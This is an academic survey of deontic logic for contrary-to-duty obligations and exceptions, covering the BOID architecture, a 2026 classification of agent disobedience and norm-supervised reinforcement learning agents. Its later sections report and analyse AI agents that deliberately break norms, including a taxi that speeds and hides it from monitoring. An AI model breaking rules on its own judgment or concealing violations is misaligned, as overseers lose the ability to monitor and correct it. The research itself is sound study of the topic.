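| Accepts | 10 | 0 |
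| Declines | 4 | 5 |

Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because he can accept and then write the review. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because he won't write it.

With these values, two contextual obligations are true. Procrastinate ought to accept unless he doesn't write the review, O(accept|⊤\¬write), and he ought to decline given that he doesn't write it, O(¬accept|¬write\⊥). The possibilist would act on the first and the actualist on the second. The 1997 logic doesn't determine which obligation he should act on, because it doesn't represent whether his failure to write is already settled when the invitation arrives. Horty represents the disagreement by how much of the tree each side considers, with possibilists comparing whole plans, including the later choice to write, and actualists comparing only the choices open to Procrastinate now.

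Proof systems for this kind of reasoning took longer to develop. Van Berkel's thesis, *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (2023), gives the first sound and complete axiomatization of temporal deontic stit logic, a set of axioms and rules that proves all and only its valid formulas. The thesis also examines the limits of contrary-to-duty reasoning about choices over time, so contrary-to-duty obligations remain a problem even when the logic includes time.

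Van der Torre had made the same argument using Chisholm's man. If the man has to tell his neighbours before he sets out, then by the time he decides whether to go, he can no longer choose whether to tell them. While he can still choose, telling them isn't clearly better than keeping quiet, because he may tell them and then stay at home. We can derive the duty to tell them and then go only by comparing whole plans, which requires a preference ordering, as in the timeless logic.

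### Duties between people

John owes Peter $1,000, and if John pays, Peter ought to give him a receipt. David Makinson, who credits the example to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, holds that the debt alone doesn't oblige Peter to give a receipt.

In the 1997 logic, we can combine the two norms into an obligation, given the debt, that John pays and Peter writes a receipt. Weakening turns this into an obligation that Peter writes a receipt unless John doesn't pay. If John refuses, the exception frees Peter from this obligation. But until it is settled whether John pays, the obligation rests on the assumption that he will.

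Such an assumption is harmless when one person has both duties. In another of Makinson's examples, manuscript instructions require 12-point type for a text area of a certain size, and a 10-point reference list if the main text is in 12-point type. An author can plan to follow the first instruction and set the references in 10-point type straight away. Peter can't count on John to obey in the same way. The 1997 logic treats the two cases alike because its formulas don't specify who has to act.

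Pigozzi and van der Torre assign each basic sentence to the agent who controls it, or to nobody, and work out each agent's duties separately. An agent may assume that it will follow its own norms, but not that other agents will follow theirs. John therefore ought to pay, but Peter has no duty to write a receipt until the payment is among the facts. Pigozzi and van der Torre leave the logical analysis of this method to future work.

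The logic also records who has a duty but not to whom they owe it. John owes the money to Peter, and he might have promised the same $1,000 to someone else. *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Liu, Marra et al., 2021) includes a paper by Stef Frijters and Thijs De Coninck on conflicts between such directed obligations.

### The lesser of two violations

Van der Torre and Tan chose to leave out time, action and individuals. Other limits follow from their truth condition, under which O(a|b\c) holds only if no b-world without a is at least as good as any b-world with a and without c.

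Suppose you have unconditional duties to save a life and to keep a promise, but you can't do both. Most people would say that you should save the life and break the promise. The logic can't rank breaking the promise as the lesser violation. Each option violates a duty that the other fulfils, so neither can be at least as good as the other, and the two are incomparable, like killing and offering a cigarette.

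We can express the priority with an "unless" clause by replacing the duty to keep the promise with O(keep|⊤\¬save), a duty to keep it unless you fail to save the life. "Not saved, promise kept" then falls under the exception, so it may rank below "saved, promise broken". But someone who has failed to save the life should presumably still keep the promise. The new norm doesn't imply this, so we have to add another, O(keep|¬save\⊥).

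These three norms allow the ranking we want but don't require it, since the two outcomes may still be incomparable. If we use a technique from Van der Torre's thesis and consider only the models in which as many pairs of worlds as possible are comparable, saving the life ranks higher.

This is still a clumsy way to express a simple priority. If we add a weaker third duty, we need four norms for it, one for each combination of keeping or breaking the two stronger duties. With ten duties, each outweighing all the weaker ones together, we would need 1,023 norms in total.

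Van der Torre had reason to be wary of a fixed list of priorities, which ranks two rules the same way in every situation even though their relative weight can change. A promise to have lunch, for example, matters less than a promise to testify at a trial. This supports letting priorities vary with the context, but an agent still needs some way to compare the two violations it faces.

Prakken and Sergot briefly considered requiring every world that fulfils a duty to be better than every world that violates it, a definition von Wright had already ruled out. They dismissed it as "much too strong a requirement to be useful". The 1997 definition weakens the requirement by letting the two mixed outcomes be incomparable, as it did for von Wright's polite and helpful acts.

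This reply depends on some worlds being incomparable. If every pair of worlds is comparable, "not at least as good" means "worse", and the 1997 definition becomes the one that Prakken and Sergot rejected. Even with incomparable worlds, the definition is very demanding. If you ought to keep your promises, then a world where you merely miss a lunch you promised to attend can't be at least as good as one where you turn up and the restaurant burns down with everyone inside. We don't have to call the world with the fire better, but we can't call it worse unless we rewrite the norm.

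### An exception that works in one direction

The rule that there must be no fence unless the cottage is by the sea has an obvious formula, O(¬fence|⊤\sea). Under the truth condition, a cottage with a fence can't be as good as an inland cottage without one, because the inland cottage fulfils the duty outside the exception. This applies even when the fenced cottage is by the sea, although neither owner has then done anything wrong.

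The clause removes seaside cottages from the worlds that fulfil the duty but not from the worlds that violate it. This suits exceptions that arise from weakening. The shopper who ought to buy pears unless she buys apples has no excuse for buying apples, so buying only apples should rank below buying only pears, but the seaside owner does have an excuse. In van der Torre's terms, the "unless" clause fits duties that a violation overshadows, not duties that an exception cancels.

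We can avoid the problem by adding ¬sea to the condition. The formula O(¬fence|¬sea\⊥) compares inland cottages only with one another and implies nothing about cottages by the sea. But then we have to list every exemption in the condition in advance, and the operator's third argument doesn't help with this.

If every pair of worlds is comparable, the exception itself can become undesirable. Suppose we keep O(¬fence|⊤\sea) and add a rule that seaside cottages must have a fence. An inland cottage without a fence is then better than a seaside cottage with one, which is better than a seaside cottage without one, so the best way to follow the rules is to stay away from the sea.

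Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. It also affects the Hansson-Lewis logics, as Horty had pointed out with an example. If guests ought not to eat with their fingers, but ought to eat with their fingers when the host serves asparagus, then none of the best worlds contains asparagus, and it follows that the host ought not to serve it.

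Van der Torre raised this difficulty in 1997 as an objection to prioritised logics, which give more specific norms higher priority. From "no fence" and "a white fence if there is a dog", such logics derive that there should be no dog. His thesis proposes a second ordering, which ranks worlds by how normal they are. To evaluate an obligation, we compare the most normal worlds that fulfil it with the most normal worlds that violate it and see which are better. Since dogs are unusual, we evaluate the general rule against fences by comparing only cottages without dogs. A cottage with a dog and a white fence can then be just as good as one with neither.

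If an act could be either a violation or an exception, this method treats it as a violation. Van der Torre defends this choice by arguing that criminals should have as few opportunities as possible to claim that their case was exceptional.

Parent's logic also orders worlds separately by how good and how normal they are, and derives both orderings from explicit lists of rules. For example, three rules of etiquette might be that guests ought not to eat with their fingers, that they ought to put a napkin on their lap, and that they ought to eat with their fingers if the host serves asparagus. A further statement, that hosts normally don't serve asparagus, determines which worlds are normal.

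In this logic, one world is at least as good as another if every rule violated in the first is also violated in the second. A rule doesn't count as violated where a more specific, conflicting rule applies, so a guest who eats asparagus with her fingers has violated nothing. Her world is as good as one where she eats soup with a spoon, so serving asparagus isn't forbidden.

With this ordering alone, the rule against eating with one's fingers would disappear, because guests now eat with their fingers in some of the best worlds. The normality ordering prevents this by limiting the general rule's comparison to the most normal worlds with and without eating with one's fingers. Neither group includes asparagus, so the rule still holds in general but not when there is asparagus. The rule about napkins holds in both cases.

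Parent's solution requires the exception to be an obligation. In Prakken and Sergot's original cottage rules, the exception is a permission (a seaside cottage *may* have a fence). Parent lists permissions that act as exceptions as a topic for future work.

### Keep your promise, and apologise for breaking it

Whether a contextual obligation is true depends on a comparison of possible worlds, not on what actually happens. The 1997 logic therefore lacks factual detachment, the rule that would derive "you ought to apologise" from "if you break your promise, you ought to apologise" and "you broke your promise".

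An agent needs some such step in order to act, but allowing it freely leads to what Prakken and Sergot call the pragmatic oddity:

1. You ought to keep your promise (premise).
2. If you don't keep it, you ought to apologise (premise).
3. You don't keep it (premise).
4. You ought to apologise (factual detachment, from lines 2 and 3).
5. You ought to keep your promise and apologise (combining lines 1 and 4).

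In standard deontic logic, line 5 means that in every ideal world you keep your promise and apologise for breaking it. This is strange but not contradictory, because someone can apologise for breaking a promise they kept.

The 1997 logic avoids line 5. Its two norms are O(keep|⊤\⊥) and O(apologise|¬keep\⊥), and we can combine duties only if they have the same condition. We can't strengthen the condition of the first norm to "you don't keep your promise", because nobody can fulfil the norm in that case. There is also a model in which both norms are true and the combined duty is false. From best to worst, it ranks keeping the promise without apologising, keeping it and apologising, breaking it and apologising, and breaking it without apologising.

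Van der Torre's cautious substitute, exact factual detachment, lets us drop a duty's condition only when that condition is all we know. If all we know is that you broke your promise, we can conclude that you ought to apologise. We can't also conclude that you ought to keep the promise, so the oddity doesn't arise, but we also have no unconditional duty left from which to infer that you did something wrong.

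To record the violation, we could add O(keep|¬keep), as van der Torre does for fences. This formula has the same condition as the duty to apologise, so the oddity may return as O(keep ∧ apologise|¬keep), depending on the rule for combining duties. Parent and van der Torre (in *Detachment in Normative Systems*) distinguish two restricted versions of that rule. One requires only that a person could fulfil both duties together, and it allows this combination because one can keep a promise and apologise. The other requires that a person could fulfil both duties while the condition holds, and it blocks the combination because a broken promise can't be kept.

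The stricter rule has a drawback. Suppose you promised to see two friends on the same evening and can't see both. You ought to see each of them, but the rule doesn't allow us to combine these into a duty to see both. Parent and van der Torre remark that the combined duty, although impossible to fulfil, would make the dilemma explicit.

They have also proposed combining only obligations that are independent of each other. The duty to apologise exists only because you broke your promise, so it is not independent of the duty to keep the promise, and the two are not combined. Promises to different friends are independent and can be combined. This addresses the problem in the example more directly, because the problem comes from how the duty to apologise arose, not from whether you can fulfil both duties. The volume edited by Liu and colleagues includes a paper by Guido Governatori, Silvano Colombo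 Tosatto and Antonino Rotolo on a defeasible deontic logic designed for the same problem.

### From obligations to norms

To know how an obligation arose, we need a record of the norms behind it, but the models of the 1997 logic contain worlds and a ranking, not norms. Jørgensen's dilemma, an older philosophical problem, also suggests treating norms separately. The order "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false, so it is hard to see how it could be a premise or conclusion of a logical argument. The statement "John ought to leave the room" can be true or false, depending on whether someone with authority has ordered him to leave.

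In 2000 Makinson and van der Torre introduced input/output logic, which separates norms from the obligations they yield. A norm is a pair (a, x), meaning that if a is the case, x ought to be. The pair has no truth value. The facts are the input, and the obligations that the norms yield for those facts are the output. Input/output logic uses ordinary propositional logic only to prepare the input and to draw consequences from the output.

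In the simplest version, called simple-minded output, we find all the logical consequences of the facts, collect x from every norm (a, x) whose condition a is among those consequences, and add all the logical consequences of the result. For a set of norms G and a set of facts A, this is out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))), where Cn stands for "all logical consequences of". To deal with violations, Makinson and van der Torre added a step that removes obligations that conflict with the facts.

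Here is how it works for the broken promise. The norms are (⊤, keep) and (¬keep, apologise), and the only fact is ¬keep.

1. Both norms apply. The condition of the first is always true, and the condition of the second is a fact.
2. Together they yield "keep" and "apologise", and therefore also "keep and apologise", which is the pragmatic oddity.
3. This output contradicts the fact that you didn't keep your promise.
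4. We look for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Any set that contains (⊤, keep) yields "keep", so the only such set is the one that contains just (¬keep, apologise).
5. The remaining norm yields "apologise", so you ought to apologise.

If step 4 produces several sets, only what they all yield is obligatory.

Pigozzi and van der Torre treat Chisholm's man the same way. If he stays at home, the norm that he should go is removed. The norm that he should tell his neighbours if he goes remains but doesn't apply, and the output is that he ought not to tell them. None of the three norms is redundant, because leaving out any one changes the output for some possible facts. This answers the old complaint that translations of Chisholm's sentences make one follow from another.

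Input/output logic also lets us choose the rules, which were fixed in the 1997 logic. Suppose one norm requires disarmament if there is a war and another requires it if there is no war. Simple-minded output yields no duty to disarm until we know whether there will be a war, whereas a stronger version that allows reasoning by cases yields one even if we don't know. Other versions let us use an obligation as the condition of a further norm, so even before Chisholm's man leaves the house, he has a duty to tell his neighbours.

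Pigozzi and van der Torre object that methods which filter the output often lose the violated obligation. For example, once there is a fence, we no longer derive that there shouldn't be one. This matters because a fence, unlike a killing, can be undone, and perhaps the owner should take it down before considering what colour to paint it.

I think explicit norms answer only half of this objection. The norm against fences is still in the rulebook even after it drops out of the calculation, so we can compare it with the facts and see that its condition holds but its requirement isn't met. That is enough to impose a fine. But the output still contains no duty to remove the fence. To derive one, we would have to distinguish between there being a fence now and there being one tomorrow, which brings back the problem of time.

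*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) has a similar consistency check and records which facts each obligation depends on. In one of its examples, a manager ought to review a budget, and if she doesn't review it, she ought not to submit it. Her obligation not to submit it depends on the fact that she hasn't reviewed it. Her duty to review it still holds, but only when no facts are assumed.

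For a long time, preference-based logics were good at contrary-to-duty obligations and norm-based logics were good at exceptions. In 2014 Horty listed unifying the two approaches as an open problem. Parent has now proved an exact correspondence for part of the new logic, after first rewriting each norm so that its condition excludes the cases where a more specific norm overrides it. For example, "Don't eat with your fingers" becomes "if there is no asparagus, don't eat with your fingers". We avoided the one-sided "unless" clause in the same way.

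A contrary-to-duty norm doesn't count as overriding, so a norm about killing gently leaves "don't kill" unchanged. To tell contrary-to-duty norms from overriding ones, Parent adopts Tan and van der Torre's 1995 test, which requires an overriding norm's condition to be compatible with obeying the norm it overrides.

After this rewriting, constrained input/output logic yields something as an obligation for certain facts exactly when it holds in all the best worlds given those facts. The proof covers Hansson's definition of obligation but not the ordering of normality. Parent prefers a definition that tolerates unresolved conflicts. For that definition, only one direction is proved. Whatever the input/output logic yields is obligatory, but the logic may fail to yield some obligations.

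Parent names priorities among obligations as the most important extension still to be made. One world counts as at least as good as another only if the other also violates every norm that it violates. A world where someone breaks a promise to save a life therefore remains incomparable with one where they keep the promise and the person dies, as it was in 1997.

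## Agents that can break norms: from 2001 to 2026

A taxi whose software prevents it from speeding does not need a logic of violations, because it never has to work out what to do once it is over the limit. Contrary-to-duty reasoning becomes useful only when a designer states the limit as a norm and leaves the agent able to break it, which seems a strange way to design a machine.

### Why not make violations impossible?

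In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) gave two reasons to represent norms explicitly. Programmers seldom do so, and one explanation is that a program already models ideal behaviour, so breaking a rule would be a fault, like crashing. The first reason, taken from Frank Dignum, is that autonomous agents may have desires that are stronger than their obligations. The second is that duties conflict, so an agent that ought to be both honest and polite will sometimes have to drop one of the two. The second reason is the better one for a designer, since an agent such as a taxi isn't built to have strong desires.

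Constraints also have to anticipate every situation. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues point out in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that people can write constraints that fit every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments. One of their examples, based on Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), is a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when the light is green, but a car is running the red light. If the dog had to obey, it would lead its owner into the road. Singh and Singh write in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) that a responsible agent must respect norms, but must also deviate from them when following them would make things worse.

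Violations can also show that a rule is bad. Slavkovik and Yu's group worry that designers will turn norms into constraints whenever an activity moves online, because blocking people is much easier there than in the physical world. Nobody could then protest a rule by openly breaking it, and the institution would lose a sign that the rule needs changing.

As these arguments show, designers can't foresee every case, but an agent may still judge the unforeseen cases badly. It could wrongly conclude that an exception is justified, which a simple speed limiter can't do.

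According to a reviewer of his 2003 article, van der Torre recommended deontic logic for systems in which agents have to reason about the consequences of violations, whether their own or other agents'. In a library whose borrowers are software agents, for example, an agent that is going to return a book late needs to know that it will owe a fine, and independence assumptions let it conclude that its other duties to the library still stand. Another agent waiting for the same book has broken no rule but should plan for the possibility that the book will be late. If the library's system could guarantee punctual returns, neither agent would need to reason about lateness.

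Agents of this kind are normative agents, which can represent norms, decide whether to follow them and reason about violations. The logics of 1997 and 2003 cover reasoning about violations but not how an agent decides to break a norm.

### Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

Broersen, Dastani, Hulstijn, Huang and van der Torre developed BOID in Amsterdam as a design for making that decision. The name stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each is a set of if-then rules, and the rules can conflict.

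The agent starts from its observations, which no rule can override. A rule is applicable if its condition is among the things the agent has accepted so far and its conclusion doesn't contradict them. The agent applies the applicable rule with the highest priority, adds its conclusion, and rechecks all the rules, since the new conclusion may have made others applicable. When no rule adds anything more, the accepted sentences form an extension, a term from Reiter's default logic. The agent then plans how to bring it about.

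The order of priority among the four sets determines the agent's type. There are 24 possible orders, but the designers keep only the six that put beliefs first. An agent that put its desires before its beliefs would be prone to wishful thinking, and might settle on a long holiday although it knows that it can't get time off work. An agent is social if its obligations come before its desires, and selfish if they come after. It is stable, or "simple-minded", if the intentions it formed earlier come before both.

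One of the paper's examples involves all four sets. An agent intends to go to a conference. If it goes, it ought not to spend too much. It would like to stay in a good hotel. But it knows that the secretary has already booked an expensive flight, so it can keep to its budget only by staying in a cheap hotel. Here are the steps for two stable agents, one social (order B, I, O, D) and one selfish (order B, I, D, O).

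| Step | Social agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | belief: the ticket is expensive | belief: the ticket is expensive |
| 2 | intention: go to the conference | intention: go to the conference |
| 3 | obligation: don't spend too much | desire: stay in a good hotel |
| 4 | belief: so the hotel must be cheap | belief: so the trip costs too much |
| 5 | the desire for a good hotel is no longer applicable | the obligation to save money is no longer applicable |

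The selfish agent violates its obligation because another rule got there first.

The program printed in the paper needs two corrections to behave this way. It pairs the expensive ticket with the good hotel where the story requires the cheap one, and it lacks the belief from the selfish agent's fourth step. Without that belief, nothing blocks the obligation to save money, so the selfish agent ends up with an expensive ticket and a good hotel and concludes that it has kept to its budget.

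The difficulty arises because BOID applies rules only forwards, from condition to conclusion. *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)* (Broersen 2020) gives an example with higher stakes. An agent intends to go to a party. If it goes, it ought to drink with its friends, and it would like to drive. If it drives, it intends not to drink. With the order B, I, O, D, the agent decides to go, then to drink, and then to drive. The intention not to drink applies only after the agent decides to drive, and by then it has already decided to drink. A person would reason backwards, from drinking to not driving.

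### Thinking ahead to a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation can matter before any violation occurs. Broersen and colleagues take an example from Dignum and others in which Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris and can't do both. If Al decides to let Bob down, he ought to tell him. Suppose Bob's task is trivial, but failing to warn him would give Al a reputation for being unreliable. Al should consider the duty to warn Bob when choosing between the tasks, even though it applies only once he has decided to let Bob down.

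A method that considers only the two conflicting promises would miss this. The fuller version of BOID therefore lets several rules share the same priority and computes each possible extension in full before the agent selects one. In one extension Al does Bob's task, and in another he does Chris's task and tells Bob. The designers left open how Al should choose between them. They list some options, including a random choice, but admit that all have drawbacks.

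Broersen also tries BOID on Chisholm's man, who ought to help his neighbours but intends to stay at home. If intentions take priority over obligations, the intention blocks the duty to go, the rule for staying at home applies, and he correctly does not tell the neighbours he is coming. If the two have equal priority, BOID yields a second extension, which Broersen considers wrong. In his slides, the man in this extension stays at home and tells the neighbours he is coming, but under the 2001 rules he goes and tells them, because the duty to tell applies only if he goes.

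In the correct extension, the man stays at home and doesn't tell his neighbours anything, but the duty he has broken is missing. BOID blocks that duty by the same test that would block a rule with an exception, so it can't distinguish overshadowing from cancelling. The extension is enough for deciding what to do next, but not for deciding whether someone owes an apology or a fine.

In his slides, Broersen questions more generally whether such an agent should be called ethical, because its morals come from the programmer who wrote the obligation rules, and a rule such as "help your neighbours" covers only one of a great many situations. He suggests adding a component with general principles such as fairness, but doesn't say how to formalise them.

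In 2012, Alechina, Dastani and Logan described norm-aware agents that consider their goals, norms and the sanctions before choosing a plan, and may break a norm and accept the sanction. In 2022, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts extended the original BOID architecture in *BOID\** to make an agent's reasons for adopting future goals explicit.

### Four ways to disobey

In their 2026 paper, Marija Slavkovik, Liuwen Yu, van der Torre, Réka Markovich and Beishui Liao mainly ask how an institution should respond to an agent that has broken a norm on purpose. They call such violations disobedience and distinguish four types.

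| Type | Example | Argument offered | Attitude to being seen | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | no justification | hides it | sanction, and a check on the monitoring |
| Norm exception | a driverless taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | a justification | indifferent | record the breach, waive or reduce the sanction |
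| Civil disobedience | activists post banned images of breasts to promote health education | an explanation of why the rule should change | wants to be seen | sanction, and a record for people reviewing the norms |
| Trolling | a car always speeds because its owner wants to show off that he can afford the fines | none | wants to be seen | sanction, and exclusion from the reform process |

They use "justification" and "excuse" in a special sense. A justification is a reason for not imposing a sanction. An excuse shows that obeying was outside the agent's control. Excuses apply to unintentional violations, which form a separate class.

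For each case, the institution first monitors, then classifies, then responds. It must record every event it observes and assign each violation to exactly one class. The normative system, N, determines which norms apply and what counts as breaking them, while a separate enforcement policy, P, determines the sanctions and which arguments the institution accepts.

Here is what happens to the two taxis, which both exceed a limit of 50 km/h:

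1. The monitor applies N. In both cases the limit applies and the taxi has broken it.
2. The institution checks any justification under P. The hurrying taxi has none. The other taxi cites the emergency, which counts if it is relevant to the speeding, fits the taxi's account of events and doesn't conflict with reliable evidence. P must also allow a waiver for such cases.
3. The hurrying taxi gets the status "breached", and the taxi with the patient gets "breached_waived".
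4. The classifier looks for a valid excuse, a declared protest or signs of trolling by the hurrying taxi. It finds none, so the case counts as direct disobedience, the class for everything left over. The other case already counts as an exception.
5. The hurrying taxi pays the fine. The institution waives the other taxi's fine but keeps the breach on record.

If the second taxi had no evidence of the emergency and the institution rejected its claim, the taxi would get the same classification as the first. The institution can correct the classification if evidence turns up later, but must record the change. Slavkovik and Yu's group admit they otherwise treat the institution as infallible, and leave appeals to future work.

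### A waived breach is still a breach

In van der Torre's terms from the 1990s, an exception cancels an obligation. If the emergency cancelled the speed limit, the taxi wouldn't have broken it, and the monitor would assign the status "compliant". In the 2026 architecture, however, the limit still applies and the taxi has broken it. Despite the name "norm exception", this is closer to the overshadowing of a prima facie duty, as when someone breaks a promise to prevent a disaster.

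The paper is not entirely consistent about this. Its summary of the four types describes an agent with a justification as expecting "no detachment", which means that the obligation never arose for it. That would be cancelling, but in the pipeline, a justification leads only to the waiver.

The architecture still allows real cancelling, because the monitor resolves conflicts between norms before it looks for breaches. If N itself exempts ambulances from the speed limit, a speeding ambulance has not breached it. A lawmaker therefore has to decide where each exception belongs. In the earlier cottage examples, the seaside exemption would go into N. An inland owner who puts up a fence overnight to keep a child away from a collapsed well could get a waiver under P.

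Keeping the breach on record is useful if, for example, a taxi company starts to report an implausible number of emergencies. But it also leaves a violation on the record of a taxi that did exactly what most people would want. In his thesis, Van der Torre similarly treated doubtful cases as violations.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, from the same conference, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) discuss machines that refuse a user's command, which is different from breaking a norm. In one example, a passenger who needs to get to hospital orders a taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The taxi refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn. They would allow this if the passenger understands that the turn is illegal and accepts liability. They wouldn't allow a user to override a refusal that protects other people, such as workers near an industrial robot, because those people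 haven't agreed to the risk. This taxi obeys the law until a person takes responsibility, whereas the earlier taxi with the patient breaks the speed limit on its own initiative and justifies itself afterwards.

### What the worlds don't contain

Contextual deontic logic could represent part of the difference between the two taxis, because "Don't speed unless there is an emergency" is an ordinary norm with a condition. But the classification also depends on whether the agent broke the norm intentionally, what reason it gives, whether it announced its action, and what the evidence supports. None of this affects how good or bad it is to speed, so a ranking of worlds cannot represent it. If two activists post the same banned image, one openly as a protest and one secretly, they break the same norm in the same way, but only the first counts as civilly disobedient.

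Relying on declared reasons is also risky. The classifier identifies a troll partly by the absence of any argument. If the rich owner announced that he was protesting against speed limits, offered a relevant explanation and said he was happy to pay, his case could pass the minimal checks for civil disobedience, and the institution would record it as a reason to review the norm.

The 2026 paper doesn't cite contextual deontic logic, but such a logic could fill a gap in it. Slavkovik and colleagues leave the step that determines which norms apply as an abstract function. Once the taxi is speeding, the monitor still has to determine whether the taxi must stop at red lights and whether speeding gives it any special duties. Van der Torre asked these questions about violation contexts in 2003.

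The paper also gives agents a method for deciding whether to disobey, based on the philosopher Chris Tucker's account of reasons. For each pair of options, the agent adds up two kinds of weight. Justifying weight counts in favour of choosing one option over the other, and requiring weight counts against choosing the other. An option is acceptable if its justifying weight is at least as great as the rival's requiring weight. It is decisive if its requiring weight exceeds the rival's justifying weight.

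In the paper's example, an activist compares open protest with obeying. Protest is acceptable because its justifying weight (8) is at least the requiring weight of obeying (3), and decisive because its requiring weight (5) exceeds the justifying weight of obeying (4). Protest is also acceptable and decisive when compared with posting the images secretly, where the same two comparisons are 6 against 4 and 4 against 3. The weights are made up to illustrate the method, and protest is decisive by only one point in each case. If the activist minded losing her account slightly more, protest would still be acceptable but no longer required.

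### A small test elsewhere

Slavkovik and Yu's group report no empirical evaluation. They say they would not have learned more about their design's weaknesses from a toy system in a narrow domain than they did from conceptual analysis.

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, did build a toy system, but they used it to test how agents decide, not how institutions respond. A rescue vehicle moves around a grid and must collect an assigned victim before a deadline. Entering a hazardous cell delays the vehicle and counts as a norm violation. They implemented five agents. One only carries out its assignment, one also stops for other victims, one avoids hazards, one does both, and a "dutiful" agent does both but stops for others only if it can still save the assigned victim.

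In the illustration, the vehicle has to rescue John and comes across Sheila on the way. The agent that merely stops for others saves Sheila but misses John's deadline. Adding the norm against hazards makes the vehicle take a safe route to Sheila, but it still reaches John too late. The dutiful agent leaves Sheila, rescues John and then picks up a third victim, Max.

In the experiments too, the dutiful agent kept a high rate of success on its assigned task while still rescuing others and respecting the norm, partly because its designers built it to do so. The other agents' failure is more informative. They calculate a detour's value only up to the moment the new victim is on board, so they ignore any deadline that expires later. Al would make the same mistake if he chose between Bob and Chris without considering that he would then have to warn Bob.

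## Why it was hardly implemented, and what was built instead

No published program, theorem prover or agent appears to use either version of contextual deontic logic, though unpublished ones may exist. The 1997 paper reports no implementation, and in it van der Torre and Tan planned to apply the logic to decision theory next.

Few later works cite the logic. In 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 26 works citing the 2003 article, two citing the 1997 paper and one citing the 1999 paper. The true numbers are probably higher, because Crossref counts only the references that publishers deposit and match to a registered work, which leaves out many theses and workshop papers. The counts also leave out a 2000 book chapter on the logic by van der Torre and Tan. A citation doesn't show that anyone used the logic, but anyone who implemented it and wrote about it would almost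 certainly have cited it. With only about one citation a year, there were probably few published implementations.

The examples have stayed in use more than the logic has. Libal and colleagues introduced their 2020 paper with the fence and the dog, which they call a classical example adapted from Prakken and Sergot, and referred readers to van der Torre for more detail. In December 2025, *A logic for default deontic reasoning* used the same example to show that having a dog overrides the ban on fences, while a fence without a dog violates the ban and triggers the duty to have a white fence.

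Other deontic logics were implemented, some of them early. Ronald Lee, who supervised van der Torre's thesis, published a deontic expert system called DX with Young Ryu in 1995. Libal and colleagues cite it among "many theorem provers for deontic reasoning", but Neufeld (2024) writes in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* that few deontic logics have a working prover. Both can be right if most of the provers are for the same few logics.

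### The pacifist merchant

One of those few is defeasible deontic logic, which Neufeld uses to control reinforcement learning agents. Such an agent tries out actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which action is likely to bring the most reward in each situation. This process involves no norms unless somebody adds them.

Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori added them in 2021 with a module called the normative supervisor. Its rules come in two kinds. A regulative rule makes something obligatory under a condition, and a constitutive rule makes one thing count as another, as jaywalking counts as breaking traffic law. If two rules conflict, an explicit priority decides between them. At each step the supervisor does the following:

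1. It translates the agent's situation into a list of facts.
2. SPINdle, an open-source theorem prover, derives the obligations that hold given those facts.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions. If every action is forbidden, it keeps those that conflict with the fewest rules.
4. The agent takes whichever remaining action promises the most reward.

In one test, the agent played Pac-Man under a rule against eating ghosts. It rarely broke the rule, and only when every available action broke some norm. But in a smaller version of the game, it won far fewer games with the supervisor than without it. The agent had learned to play without the rule, so the supervisor kept interrupting plans that depended on breaking it. Neufeld compares this to a car that plans a route through a private road and has to turn back at the entrance, which it can't do legally if the street leading there is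 one-way.

The remedy was to include the norms in training, by giving the agent a penalty whenever it broke one. This worked well for avoiding violations but badly for what comes after them, as Neufeld showed with another game. A merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them across a map to a market. Bandits attack in the dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, try to escape or hand over the goods. Handing them over counts as negotiating. The merchant has two norms:

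- Stay out of dangerous areas.
- If you are in one and under attack, negotiate.

The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it is relevant here because every route to the market passes through at least one dangerous area. After training with the penalty, the merchant avoided the second dangerous area, which it could have crossed for extra profit. In the first dangerous area it fought, because every action there broke the first norm and earned the same penalty, and fighting was the most profitable. The norm about negotiating therefore had no effect.

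Neufeld's solution is to count violations. An action violates an obligation if the prover can derive the obligation but can't derive that the agent has fulfilled it.

| Action under attack | Stay out of danger | Negotiate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | broken | broken | 2 |
| Try to escape | broken | broken | 2 |
| Hand over the goods | broken | kept | 1 |

With the count added, the merchant handed over its goods. On a second map, avoiding one dangerous area meant crossing two others later. The merchant chose to enter the one area because one violation now was better than two later.

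### What a count can and can't settle

Counting also handles the gentle murderer, much as Prakken and Sergot's comparison of violated norms did.

The shopper example takes slightly more work to encode, because a rule in defeasible deontic logic can't require "apples or pears" directly. We can require her to buy fruit and add that apples and pears each count as fruit. Buying only pears then breaks no rule. Buying apples breaks one, and also buying pears makes no difference, which matches the 1997 logic. Buying nothing also breaks one rule, so by this count it is exactly as bad as buying apples, whereas van der Torre and Tan left the two incomparable.

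Neither method gives one duty more weight than another. If you must save a life and keep a promise but can't do both, each choice breaks one norm, so the two choices tie. Neufeld suggests weighting violations in such dilemmas as future work. The current system also always puts the norms before the task, so an agent can't break a norm however important its task is.

Another limit is that the formula the agent uses to plan ahead counts each step that breaks any norm as one violation, however many norms the step breaks. Neufeld describes the method as minimising the expected number of violations over time, with later ones counting for less, but the number of violations matters only for choosing between actions that are equally good by the formula's measure. So the merchant would rather take one step that breaks five norms than two steps that break one norm each.

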